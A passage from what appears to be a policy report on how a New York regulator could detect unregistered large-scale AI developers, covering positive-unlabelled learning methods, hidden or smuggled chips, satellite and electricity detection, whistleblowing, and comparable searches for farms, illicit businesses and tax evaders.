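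To use these methods, the regulator would need features that affect whether a company registers but are only weakly related to whether it trains large models. Press coverage, the size of the legal department and whether the company sells AI to the public are reasonable candidates, though none appears in purchase records. The regulator would then compare companies with the same values for these features. Bekker and Davis (2018) say it is enough for every such group to contain some records that identify a positive with certainty. This is at least plausible here, because a 10^26 run takes the same number of operations however well known the company is.

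But there are far too few registered developers for this. Four yes-or-no features create 16 groups, and eight registered developers can fill at most eight of them. Even if the regulator splits the example's table by just one feature, whether a company sells AI to the public, all the laboratories may fall on one side and the three industrial companies on the other, where nobody has registered. A model could extrapolate from famous companies to obscure ones, but the answer would depend mostly on the curve the analyst chose.

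### Splitting registered developers into groups

Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, deal with the bias by sorting the labelled positives into clusters of similar cases. They estimate how many hidden positives resemble each cluster and add up the estimates, so SCAR has to hold only within each cluster.

Suppose instead that six of the eight registered developers rent their chips and two own them, while one of the missing developers rents and three own. If the regulator treats the registered developers as one group, it will expect three-quarters of the missing ones to be renters. It finds only one unlabelled renter, so its estimate can be at most 1 ÷ (6/8), or about 1.3 missing developers. If it handles renters and owners separately, it finds one missing renter and three missing owners, which gives the correct total of four.

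Kumar and Lambert generated artificial data with five kinds of positive. Each kind had 400 labelled cases, but among the hidden positives the most common kind was 16 times as frequent as the rarest. PULSNAR's estimates were close to the true value for every share of hidden positives they tried, from 1% to 50%. The other methods, including DEDPUL, overestimated or underestimated at least some of the shares.

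PULSNAR mainly requires each kind of hidden positive to have counterparts in the labelled set. Kumar and Lambert warn that its estimate may otherwise be too low. In this section's main example, no industrial company has registered, so PULSNAR would also estimate that one developer is missing.

The method can also overestimate the number of missing developers, because it may count the same ones twice if it splits similar companies into two clusters. The procedure for choosing the number of clusters always produces at least two. With eight names, a regulator would do better to group the companies by hand, for example by separating those that own chips from those that rent them. The first industrial company to register would then be a much more useful training example than a ninth laboratory, because the classifier has no other example from an industrial company.

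### Learning what non-developers look like

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, allow the hidden positives to be completely different from the labelled ones. Their method needs two unlabelled sets and assumes that the negatives have the same distribution in both. The labelled positives must be typical of the positives in the first set but need not be typical of those in the second.

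One of their methods uses the labelled positives and the first unlabelled set to work out what negatives look like, then trains a classifier to pick out cases in the second set that don't look like those negatives. A regulator's first set might be the customers of a cloud provider that had already checked whether each of its large customers was a developer. The second set would be everyone else. The classifier could then flag an unusual company even if it looked nothing like OpenAI or Anthropic.

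Hammoudeh and Lowd's method worked well on handwritten digits, even when the hidden positives were entirely different digits from the labelled ones. In one such test, its error rate was 3.1%, compared with 30.9% for an ordinary positive-unlabelled method. But when the labelled positives were typical of all positives, the ordinary method did better, with an error rate of 5.5% against at least 10% for their methods.

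They also ran a more realistic test, training on spam from 2005 and testing on email from 2007, half of which was spam. Across three versions of the test, their methods' best error rates were between 25% and 29%, while the ordinary method's were about 41%. A classifier trained on labelled 2007 email had an error rate of 0.6%. The legitimate email had also changed, since the earlier messages came largely from Enron and the later ones from a university server. If a classifier were wrong about a quarter of the non-developers in the 10,000-entity example, it would flag about 2,500 of them.

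The assumption that negatives don't change is plausible for some customers, such as banks and film studios, which probably rent computing in much the same way from different providers. But a cloud provider's customers don't represent companies that own their machines, so the classifier might flag every large company with its own data centre. It would also need usage records to distinguish an industrial company that trains on 8,000 chips all year from a chatbot company that uses the same number. Finally, Hammoudeh and Lowd treat the share of positives in both sets as known, but the regulator is trying to find out this share.

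### Testing the assumption with about ten labels

In principle, a regulator could check whether its data contradict SCAR. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a statistical test that compares the labelled positives with an estimate of the full set of positives:

1. Assume that the total number of positives is known, say 12 developers.
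2. Train an ordinary classifier to predict who is labelled. Add the highest-scoring unlabelled entities to the labelled ones until there are 12.
3. Measure how much the features of the eight registered developers differ from those of all 12.
4. Give each of the 12 a random label with a probability of 8/12, and measure the difference again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
5. Reject SCAR if the real difference is larger than about 95% of the random ones.

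On artificial data with 500 cases, about 125 of them labelled, the test almost always detected a strong departure from SCAR. Detecting weaker departures required considerably more data. Results on real data varied with how the labels depended on the features. On a breast cancer dataset, the version that Teisseyre and colleagues recommend detected a moderate departure 24% of the time under one labelling scheme and 95% of the time under another.

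They don't report results for around ten labels, but a simplified calculation suggests how low the power would be. Suppose the regulator knows all 12 developers. Six are famous and have a 90% chance of registering, and six are obscure and have a 45% chance. On average, about eight will register. A standard exact test of whether famous developers register more often, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would detect this difference only about 30% of the time. The real test should do worse, because the regulator has to guess which unlabelled entities are developers.

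The test adds the entities that most resemble the registered developers, so it would leave out the three industrial companies and add the late laboratory and three other entities, perhaps chatbot companies. It would then be comparing the registered developers with companies chosen partly for their similarity, and could easily fail to reject SCAR. The test also needs an estimate of the total number of developers, 12 in this example, and the usual estimates assume SCAR. Overestimating the total often made the test reject SCAR wrongly. A regulator already has good reasons to doubt SCAR and shouldn't take a passed test as evidence that registered developers are typical.

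### Companies that change their records

If companies know which features a regulator looks at, those that want to stay hidden can change them. Researchers study this problem as strategic classification. In a typical model, a company learns roughly how the scoring works and changes its features if the benefit outweighs the effort. The analyst tries to choose a scoring rule that still works after companies respond, usually by giving more weight to features that are hard to change.

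Many features of purchase records are easy to change. A developer can sign three 30-day contracts instead of one 90-day contract, rent through several resellers, or put the account in the name of an unfamiliar subsidiary. The computation and bandwidth a training run needs are much harder to reduce, as Seferis and Fist argue.

The small fine for not registering may limit how many companies hide their purchases by renting through resellers. If doing so added 1% to a $190 million computing bill, it would cost $1.9 million, about five times the $365,000 fine for a full year without filing. A company that cared only about the fine would have no reason to pay that. Those that did pay would probably have stronger motives, such as keeping their owners' names or the existence of a project secret, and would be the companies a regulator most wanted to find.

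Unlike evaders, registered developers have no reason to disguise how they buy computing. Over time, evaders' records would look less and less like those of the registered developers in the labelled set. Keeping the list of features secret would slow this, but registered developers would learn what data the regulator requested, and a company that challenged a flag in court might learn more.

The study of Greek energy firms faces the same difficulty, since fraudulent firms manipulate the figures they report. It therefore adds information about business networks, which can reveal fraud that doesn't show in a firm's own figures. For AI developers, the equivalent would be the records of chip sellers, resellers and data-centre landlords. These would be harder to falsify than a company's own accounts, because the company would need help from several others to make all their invoices agree.

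### Changes in hardware and training

The records would also become outdated even if no one tried to hide. Converting chips to H100-equivalents accounts for faster hardware if the regulator keeps the conversion table current.

Changes in training methods are harder to correct for. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the computing looks like inference. Methods that train one model across several sites with little communication would make fast networking a weaker sign of a developer. If registered developers adopted a method earlier or later than unregistered ones, the classifier would learn the wrong pattern.

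The kinds of companies that train large models will probably change too, because training with 10^26 operations is likely to become cheaper. Halving the price would cut the cost of the example run to about $95 million, which more companies outside the AI industry could afford. These newcomers may have little in common with the laboratories that registered first.

Non-developers will change at the same time. Many more companies may soon run AI agents on thousands of chips without training any models, so an amount of computing that was unusual in 2026 could be ordinary by 2028. This would violate the assumption that the negatives don't change. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that when both groups change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without more data or assumptions.

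At a minimum, the regulator should retrain the classifier regularly, using records from the same months for every entity. If the regulator compared a registered developer's 2026 purchases with other companies' 2028 purchases, the classifier might mostly learn to tell old records from new ones.

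## Developers that never appear in the records

The three industrial companies in the main example of the last section had rows in the regulator's table, but the classifier scored them too low. The regulator could still have found them by sorting the table by chip-hours, but neither scoring nor sorting can reveal a developer that has no row.

Suppose that two more developers, besides the 12 in the table, train on chips that nothing in the records links to them. The true total is then 14, and 57% of developers have registered instead of 67%. Even a perfect estimator would give 12, because it estimates the share of developers among the entities in the table. Comparing the register with a second list could account for the two missing developers, but only if the second list came from a source other than purchase and cloud records.

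Developers may well be partly missing from the records more often than entirely missing. The records can place a company below New York's threshold if it rents some of its chips from a foreign provider that shares no data, or if the regulator fails to link a subsidiary's account to it.

### How a developer can be missing

Developers are most often missing from chip sales records because another company owns the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates who holds the world's AI chips, credits rented chips to the cloud company and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of theirs. A regulator with every chip maker's sales records but no cloud records could therefore miss both developers. Joint ventures and companies set up to finance a single data centre can also hold a developer's chips under an unfamiliar name.

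When smugglers divert chips, the seller has a record of the first buyer but often knows nothing about the final user. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world's stock. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, though prosecutors have not yet proved most of the allegations in court. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch assumes investigators have found between 10% and 80% of it.

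Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The disputed 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a very large training run of 10^26 operations in 26 days at the rate assumed earlier. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of these chips went to China, but a regulator could not tell from Nvidia's ledger alone who was using them.

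Public documents capture very little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutions buying another 56 restricted chips. It says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

Many users of smuggled chips wouldn't have to register in New York, because the law doesn't cover companies that keep their models out of the state. But a large foreign company that offered its model to New Yorkers would have to register, and DIGIT, the state's registration office, might have no record of the model's training.

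Foreign providers create a similar gap without any smuggling. Customs data in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, which leaves 18% elsewhere. A provider in a country with no information-sharing agreement has little reason to answer questions from a New York agency. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that even American providers do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, and apparently do not tell the US government either.

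Government programmes may be missing from the records because a ministry owns the chips and keeps the project secret. The ministry would be exempt from registering in New York, but a company that trained the model under contract might have to register, even if it bought no computing power itself.

Some projects use too little computing power to stand out from thousands of ordinary customers. Most of them are far below the registration threshold and have no duty to register today, but this would change if legislators lowered it.

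### Chips without a known owner

Chip sales give a rough idea of how much computing power could be missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used Epoch AI's data to set an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster:

1. Start with the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and subtract the 15.7 million that Epoch has assigned to a named company. This leaves 4.5 million, or 22%.
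2. Divide the remainder by what is known about it. About 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones.
3. Assume that researchers could trace much of this remainder as well, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster can't contain more chips than this, even if one owner has collected them all.

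Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are H100-equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch analysis, gives the same total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents for the end of March 2026.

The third step is a judgement, and a million may be too low given the smuggling estimates. Epoch leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so most of them are presumably among the 3.36 million. Smuggled chips alone would account for two-thirds of the million at the median estimate of 660,000, and would exceed it at the top of the range.

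The 15.7 million is also less certain than the word "traced" suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its ownership estimates come mostly from dividing up total sales. Nvidia reported that its five largest customers provided slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch splits such revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending, then converts the revenue into chips. This is a sensible way to estimate Microsoft's share of the market, but no one has followed individual chips to its data centres. A regulator with Nvidia's sales ledger could produce a considerably more accurate estimate.

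The total has also grown since March. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Broadcom alone shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If the untraced share has stayed the same, the number of untraced chips has risen with the total.

Far fewer chips have a known location than a known owner. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 46% of the world's chips, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, according to the *Methodology* for its data center database. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts coverage at 26% at the end of March 2026 and 44% in September. Koopmanschap and Barten gave a figure of 15% in July 2026, which was already out of date. It matches the figure in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, when the database covered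 13 large American sites.

Coverage has tripled in about a year, which suggests that many of the chips were unlocated because Epoch hadn't looked for them yet, not because they were hidden. But more than half of the world's AI computing power is probably still at sites missing from the most detailed public database.

### Why a limit on chips is not a count of developers

Epoch AI's figures show only two known data centres with more than a million H100-equivalents of computing power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million, and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has just over a million. The chips at Abilene and their supporting equipment can draw 824 megawatts (MW), too much to hide plausibly. Koopmanschap and Barten think even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal. The chip totals therefore do little to limit the size of a single hidden site, because its buildings and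 power supply would reveal it first.

The totals constrain the number of developers even less. A million H100s could support about 31 developers if each reached the New York threshold by running 32,000 chips for 90 days, or 125 if each used 8,000 chips for a year. There could also be no such developers, because the missing chips might all be running chatbots, recommending videos or sitting in a reseller's warehouse.

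A hidden developer could also use chips with known owners instead of the missing ones. There are far more of these, 15.7 million, and most of their owners rent chips out or use them for several purposes. Epoch AI notes that users other than the leading AI laboratories have a lot of the world's AI computing power. The regulator can't tell who rented a chip in March just from knowing that Amazon owns it. An unregistered developer could rent 32,000 of Amazon's chips through a foreign reseller, and the chip accounts would still balance.

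A regulator could measure the gap more directly by checking its records against sites that somebody else has found. Epoch's database had 99 data centres in late November 2026. If the regulator's records identified the main users of 70 of them, its coverage of large, publicly known sites would be about 70%. The regulator could then ask the operators of the other 29 who their customers were. Its coverage of small or secret sites would presumably be worse.

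### Satellite images and electricity

Researchers can use satellite images to find a data centre without the owner's help. Epoch looks for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Once it has found a site, Epoch estimates the site's computing power from building permits and the number and size of the cooling units.

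Satellite images can provide evidence of a data centre even where the operator's government shares no records. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, based partly on satellite images of its cooling equipment.

Size limits what satellites can find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, based on a satellite-image classifier by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below it, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. They give a physical reason for the limit:

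- **About 10,000 H100-equivalents.** The site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which would look odd on a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres.
- **About 1,000.** Ordinary air-cooled chillers are enough, and many hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too.
- **About 100.** Everything fits in a 12-metre shipping container with standard air-conditioning.

A developer training on 32,000 H100s in one place would need about 32 MW, so satellites could probably see the site. A company training on 8,000 for a year would need about 8 MW, just under the limit for satellite detection. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

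In practice the limit may be higher than 10 MW, since recognising a data centre in a picture is much easier than knowing which picture to look at. Epoch says that it can miss obscure sites and that the many data centres under 100 MW could together have significant computing power. Some large sites are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data-centre building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

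Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their owners are trying to conceal them. Reaching New York's compute threshold in a 90-day training run would take a facility in the lower half of that range.

Electricity records can provide an independent clue. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company would notice a 10 MW customer but might not know what the power was for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of this size worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady power. At 100 kW, the United States alone has millions of commercial customers that could look similar. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the electricity company's records.

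Satellite and power data could give a regulator a list of buildings worth asking about, but not the names of the developers using them. The regulator would still have to ask the operators for those. Epoch often can't establish who uses a data centre even after it has worked out the owner, size and power supply, because the rental agreements are secret.

### Payments, people and inspections

Bank records may identify a developer even if its computing power is in another company's name, because somebody has to pay for it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring. A company that pays $190 million to an unknown data-centre operator would be worth questioning, as would a trading firm that suddenly hires fifty specialists in training large models.

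Other researchers have paid less attention to financial intelligence. In Koopmanschap and Barten's review of eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements, six include satellite surveillance and two include financial intelligence. DIGIT may be better placed than most regulators to try it, because its parent department already supervises many banks, but it is unclear whether DIGIT could lawfully use those banks' payment data to find unregistered developers.

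Employees may know things that payments and satellite images don't show. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six ways for countries to check on each other's large-scale AI computing. Three rely on equipment inside or attached to AI chips, so they are of little use for chips without it. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements.

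Rewards could encourage more people to come forward. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in sanctions and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At the same rates, a whistleblower would get only $36,500 to $109,500 of New York's $365,000 fine for a full year without filing. An engineer who could easily earn more than that in a year might not risk their career for it. The state would probably have to offer a fixed reward or rely on people who were worried about the model itself.

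Fewer people may also know about each project in future. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the work of AI research, and a project with five employees has fewer potential whistleblowers than one with 500.

Inspectors can check what is inside a data centre only if they know where it is. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because a few companies make nearly all the chips. Comparing the count at a site with the owner's purchases could reveal a discrepancy like the one at Megaspeed, but it wouldn't show where the missing chips had gone.

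Scher also discusses short-notice inspections of undeclared sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the host can't refuse. No country has ever done so. A New York agency has no comparable power abroad and would need a court's help to search a building in Texas.

Apart from tips that name a company, these sources mostly produce leads about buildings, payments or shipments. An investigator has to identify the company behind each lead before the classifier can score that company. By then, the investigator may already know more about the company than the score would show.

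### When training needs fewer chips

Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which an enforcement method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden sites to reach this point before chip tracking or the monitoring of known sites does, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check.

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. If legislators lowered New York's threshold to keep covering those models, the law would apply to smaller developers, which would be harder to find. The table shows what a 90-day run would require at lower thresholds, assuming the same price and chip performance as before and about 1 kilowatt of power per H100.

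| Threshold, in operations | H100s needed | Rental cost | Power | Simultaneous runs on a million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | $190 million | 32 MW | 31 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | $19 million | 3.2 MW | 310 |
| 10^24 | 320 | $1.9 million | 0.3 MW | 3,100 |

An ordinary training run at 10^25 operations, the European Union's current threshold, needs a site no bigger than those the satellite classifier missed. A run at 10^24 costs less than many companies spend on office rent, so the payments wouldn't stand out either. Commercial cloud records might still contain such a customer, but a regulator would have to collect records for far more accounts.

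Two other developments make the current threshold harder to enforce even if it never changes. Newer chips fit the same computing power into smaller buildings. Methods that need little communication between sites would let a developer split a run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with 5,000 chips each. Seven of these could complete a 10^26 run in about 90 days if they lost little speed by working apart, and each would use only about 5 MW.

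Developers also don't need large sites for much of the research that makes training more efficient. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a developer still needs more chips to find out which ones are useful.

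The largest developers are becoming easier to see. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. To compete with the best models, a company needs sites that are visible in satellite images and contracts worth billions of dollars. Developers are most likely to go unnoticed if they are content to build what the leaders could build a year or two earlier.

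Tracking each new chip from the factory would help find both large and small projects, because every chip would have a known holder even if a developer used only a few. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible while TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three companies make the memory those chips need. But tracking would start with new chips, so someone would still have to find the millions already in use. The regulator would also need cloud records to know who was renting chips.

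## What similar searches in other fields have found

Environmental agencies, tax authorities and police forces also have to find businesses that want to stay hidden. Researchers have built classifiers for several of these searches, some using PU learning. They mostly tested the classifiers on known cases held back from training. Only two of the studies below also include checks of new cases that the classifier flagged.

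### Farms, mines and wetlands missing from official records

A regulator can sometimes find what is missing from a register without a classifier. *Deep Learning with Satellite Imagery to Enhance Environmental Enforcement* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu, 2020) reports that environmental authorities in Massachusetts compared satellite images with permit records by hand and identified 3,000 places where someone had filled in wetland without a permit. This works for wetlands because a permit applies to a particular place, and an image shows whether the wetland there is gone. New York's register lists companies, so a regulator has to link accounts before comparing the register with anything.

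Handan-Nader and colleagues looked for large livestock farms in North Carolina on aerial images. The US Environmental Protection Agency has no reliable list of these farms, partly because of lawsuits over its authority to require permits. The agency's data were too out of date to use as labels, as Ho explains in *Deep learning to map concentrated animal feeding operations*, so the researchers used a count that two environmental groups had made by hand in 2013 and 2014. The groups had looked for every farm, including those whose owners hadn't told the state about them, so the labels were probably more representative than a list of permit holders would have been.

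The researchers divided images of the whole state into 1.68 million tiles, each about 300 metres across. About one tile in 270 contained a farm. Research assistants labelled some 24,000 tiles as showing a pig farm, a poultry farm or neither. Because the team had confirmed negatives, it could train ordinary classifiers instead of using PU learning. It deliberately added negatives that look like farms from the air, such as mobile-home parks and aircraft hangars. A regulator could similarly investigate a few dozen companies that run large chatbots and add the confirmed non-developers to its training data.

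On tiles held back from training, the poultry classifier had an AUC of 0.99 when the tile showed a sizable part of the farm. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The researchers then examined 4,659 locations that the classifier had flagged as poultry farms and found that 73% were poultry farms. The flagged locations included 70% of the farms in the groups' count. They also included farms that the groups hadn't recorded, probably because the images were newer, and these equalled about 15% of the groups' count. The researchers made these checks on images and did not visit the farms.

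The classifier found farms, but a correctly flagged farm had not necessarily broken a rule. In North Carolina, a poultry farm that stores its manure as dry litter doesn't need a separate permit. A classifier for AI developers would likewise find companies that train large models, including those that New York's law exempts.

North Carolina also provides some direct evidence that businesses with permits differ from those without. Handan-Nader and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Martin, Emanuel and Vose that compared farm locations with a national land-cover map. The map classified the land under 84% of farms with permits, but only 43% of farms without them, as cropland or natural land such as forest. Many poultry farms don't need a permit, so the difference may come from which farms the law covers rather than which owners obey it. Even so, a classifier that learned from permit holders and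 used land cover as a feature would learn a pattern that doesn't fit many of the farms without permits.

Brazil offers a closer parallel to New York's register. *Mining and Tailings Dam Detection In Satellite Imagery Using Deep Learning*, a 2020 study, took its first labels from two official databases and aimed to identify mines and tailings dams, which hold mining waste, anywhere in the country. A mine that the classifier finds but the databases lack would be the equivalent of an unregistered developer. Labels from official records are probably less of a problem for mines than for AI developers, because an open pit looks much the same whether or not its owner has registered it. The nearest equivalent in computing records is total chip-hours, which a developer needs whether or not it complies with the law.

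Errors in official records can matter as much as the choice of method. *CAFOSat* (2026), a newer set of images of American livestock farms, uses public inventories, whose coordinates often miss the buildings. Correcting the coordinates often improved results about as much as changing the type of classifier. A regulator could make a similar error by matching a registered developer to the wrong cloud accounts. With eight registered developers, one such mistake would make an eighth of the labels wrong, so staff should probably check every match by hand before they compare PU methods.

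The dates of the records have to match too. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) proposes a system for Indian cities in which a classifier finds new buildings on satellite images and officials compare them with plans and permits from the same period, since images alone cannot show that a building is unplanned. So far only the image classifiers have been tested, on data from outside India. If a regulator compared usage logs from June with a January copy of the register, a company that had registered in March would look like an unregistered developer.

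### Massage businesses that advertise and those that don't

Shomali, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used PU learning to look for American massage businesses that sell sex. They had phone-location data from 2024 for 19,567 businesses. They labelled 920 as positive because the business's phone number appeared in advertisements on an adult-services website. They left the other 18,647 unlabelled, since an illicit business may not advertise there.

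The data had one row per business per week, with 28 features such as when customers came, how long they stayed, how far they had travelled, and how steady the number of visits was. Shomali and colleagues used Mordelet and Vert's repeated sampling method. In each of 50 rounds, they trained a random forest to distinguish the 18,903 weeks in which a labelled business was advertising from an equal number of unlabelled weeks.

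The classifier's AUC was 0.97 when a fifth of the positive weeks were hidden among the unlabelled ones, but 0.83 when every week from a fifth of the labelled businesses was held out.

The most likely reason for the gap is that in the first test, the classifier had usually trained on other weeks from the same business. Two groups of features that change little from week to week, the steadiness of visits and the business's location, accounted for about 71% of feature importance. The location features did not differ between high-risk and low-risk businesses. Shomali and colleagues think these features helped the classifier interpret the others in different areas, but they could also have helped it recognise businesses from its training data. A regulator with monthly rows for each developer could easily make the same mistake, so it should hold out all of a company's months together when testing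 a classifier.

In the second test, the top 10% of the ranking contained 53% of the held-out businesses, and the top 1% contained 17%. The top 1% was a list of about 160 businesses, about 29 of them known positives, so at least 18% of the list was correct, compared with about 1% for a random list. The real figure could be higher, because some of the unlabelled businesses on the list may also have been illicit.

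The 53% probably applies only to businesses that advertise. Shomali and colleagues quote an estimate by the Polaris Project, an anti-trafficking organisation, that the United States has about 9,000 illicit massage businesses. The top 10% of the ranking is fewer than 2,000 businesses, so if most of the 9,000 were in the data, it could contain at most about a fifth of them. Shomali and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns they found may be typical of businesses that advertise and not of all illicit ones. Registered developers have also made themselves known, so patterns found among them may not be typical of all developers.

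Shomali and colleagues got the AUC of 0.83 by ranking each business by its highest weekly score. Ranking by average score gave only 0.70. A training run might last 90 days, so a regulator should probably rank companies by their highest-scoring months rather than their yearly average. The classifier's average precision fell from 0.84 to 0.66 when the researchers labelled every week of an advertising business as positive, including the weeks when it wasn't advertising. DIGIT, New York's registration office, could avoid this problem by asking registered developers when their training runs took place and labelling only those months as positive.

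The study reports no inspections, so nobody knows whether the unlabelled businesses with the highest scores were illicit.

### Tax evaders and two confirmed flags

The Greek study of energy firms, *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, is the only one of these studies in which government inspections confirmed any flags. The tax authority had prioritised 550 firms for inspection in 2023, and inspectors had found 37 of them non-compliant. The other 513 had either passed an inspection or not been inspected. The classifier therefore ranked firms that officials already considered worth inspecting, which is closer to ranking the 300 heavy users in the running example than to ranking all 10,000 entities.

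Each firm had 13 features, ten of which were yearly counts of different alerts from an electronic monitoring system. The researchers also had three networks of relationships between firms, which they describe only as Networks 1 to 3 for confidentiality. Their model computes separate scores from the firm's own features and from each network, then adds them on a log-odds scale. An inspector can therefore see which source raised a firm's total score.

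The researchers held out each of the 37 known cases in turn. On average, the held-out firm ranked 14th among the unlabelled firms, and the AUC was 0.974. A version of the model that treated every unlabelled firm as honest did just as well, with an AUC of 0.975. This agrees with Elkan and Noto's result that the PU correction changes the predicted probabilities much more than the ranking. Adding network information made a larger difference, raising the AUC of the non-negative PU method from 0.77 to 0.97.

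The researchers then looked at the six unlabelled firms with the highest scores. The tax authority had already reinspected two of them for its own reasons and found both non-compliant. It selected the other four for follow-up inspections.

Two correct flags out of two is encouraging but weak evidence. With so few inspections, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be as low as 16%. The authority also chose the two firms itself, presumably because it had reason to suspect them. Two of the four firms still awaiting inspection are more interesting, because their own figures made fraud look less likely and only the networks raised their scores. Finding fraud at these two firms would support the idea that links between companies can reveal a firm that has disguised its own records.

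The study also estimated that about five of the 513 unlabelled firms were non-compliant, with an 80% interval of zero to eight. This may be too low. In simulations with 15 hidden cases, the estimate averaged seven when the cases were hidden at random and 4.5 when the least suspicious cases were the most likely to be hidden. The ranking was also less accurate in the second situation, where the top 15 unlabelled firms included 22% of the hidden cases, compared with 39% when hiding was random. If developers with unremarkable records are the least likely to register, a regulator's estimate would probably be too low as well.

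In *RR-PU*, Cao, Ruan and colleagues (2024) tried to detect tax evasion without knowing the label frequency in advance. The first stage copies the 10% of unlabelled taxpayers that look most like evaders into the labelled set, then estimates the share of hidden evaders by comparing this enlarged set with the unlabelled one. The copying is meant to reduce the error when honest taxpayers resemble evaders. The second stage trains the classifier and adjusts the estimated label frequency at the same time, so that an error in the first stage doesn't carry through unchanged.

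On three sets of Chinese tax data, this method had AUCs of 0.974, 0.964 and 0.990, slightly better than the best of nine other methods on each. But Cao and colleagues started with data in which every taxpayer's status was known and hid the labels of half the evaders at random, so the SCAR assumption was true by design. Evaders also weren't rare. Judging by the published scores, they probably made up close to half of one dataset and between a tenth and a fifth of the other two.

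The first stage would work very badly on the register. It would add 999 entities, ten per cent of the 9,992 unlabelled ones, to the eight registered developers, and at most four of the 999 would be developers. A regulator could add far fewer, but it would have to guess how many, which is close to guessing the number of unregistered developers.

Tax researchers sometimes use the word "validated" for results that no inspector has checked. *Tax Evasion Risk Management Using a Hybrid Unsupervised Outlier Detection Method* (Savić, Atanasijević and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 90% and 98% of the outliers found in Serbian taxpayer records were "internally validated", meaning that two different detection methods picked out the same taxpayers. Both methods used the same records, so both could flag an unusual but honest business as an evader. Similarly, a bank with an unusually large computing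 bill might be near the top of both a classifier's ranking and a list sorted by chip-hours without being an AI developer.

### Auctions with only one bidder

The studies of massage businesses and tax evasion learned from known offenders. Goryunova, Baklanov and Ianovski (2021) instead learned from cases they assumed were honest, in *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning*. They studied about 1.36 million small Russian government purchases from 2014 to 2018, 48% of which attracted only one bidder. A single bid may be a sign of corruption, or a remote town may have only one supplier.

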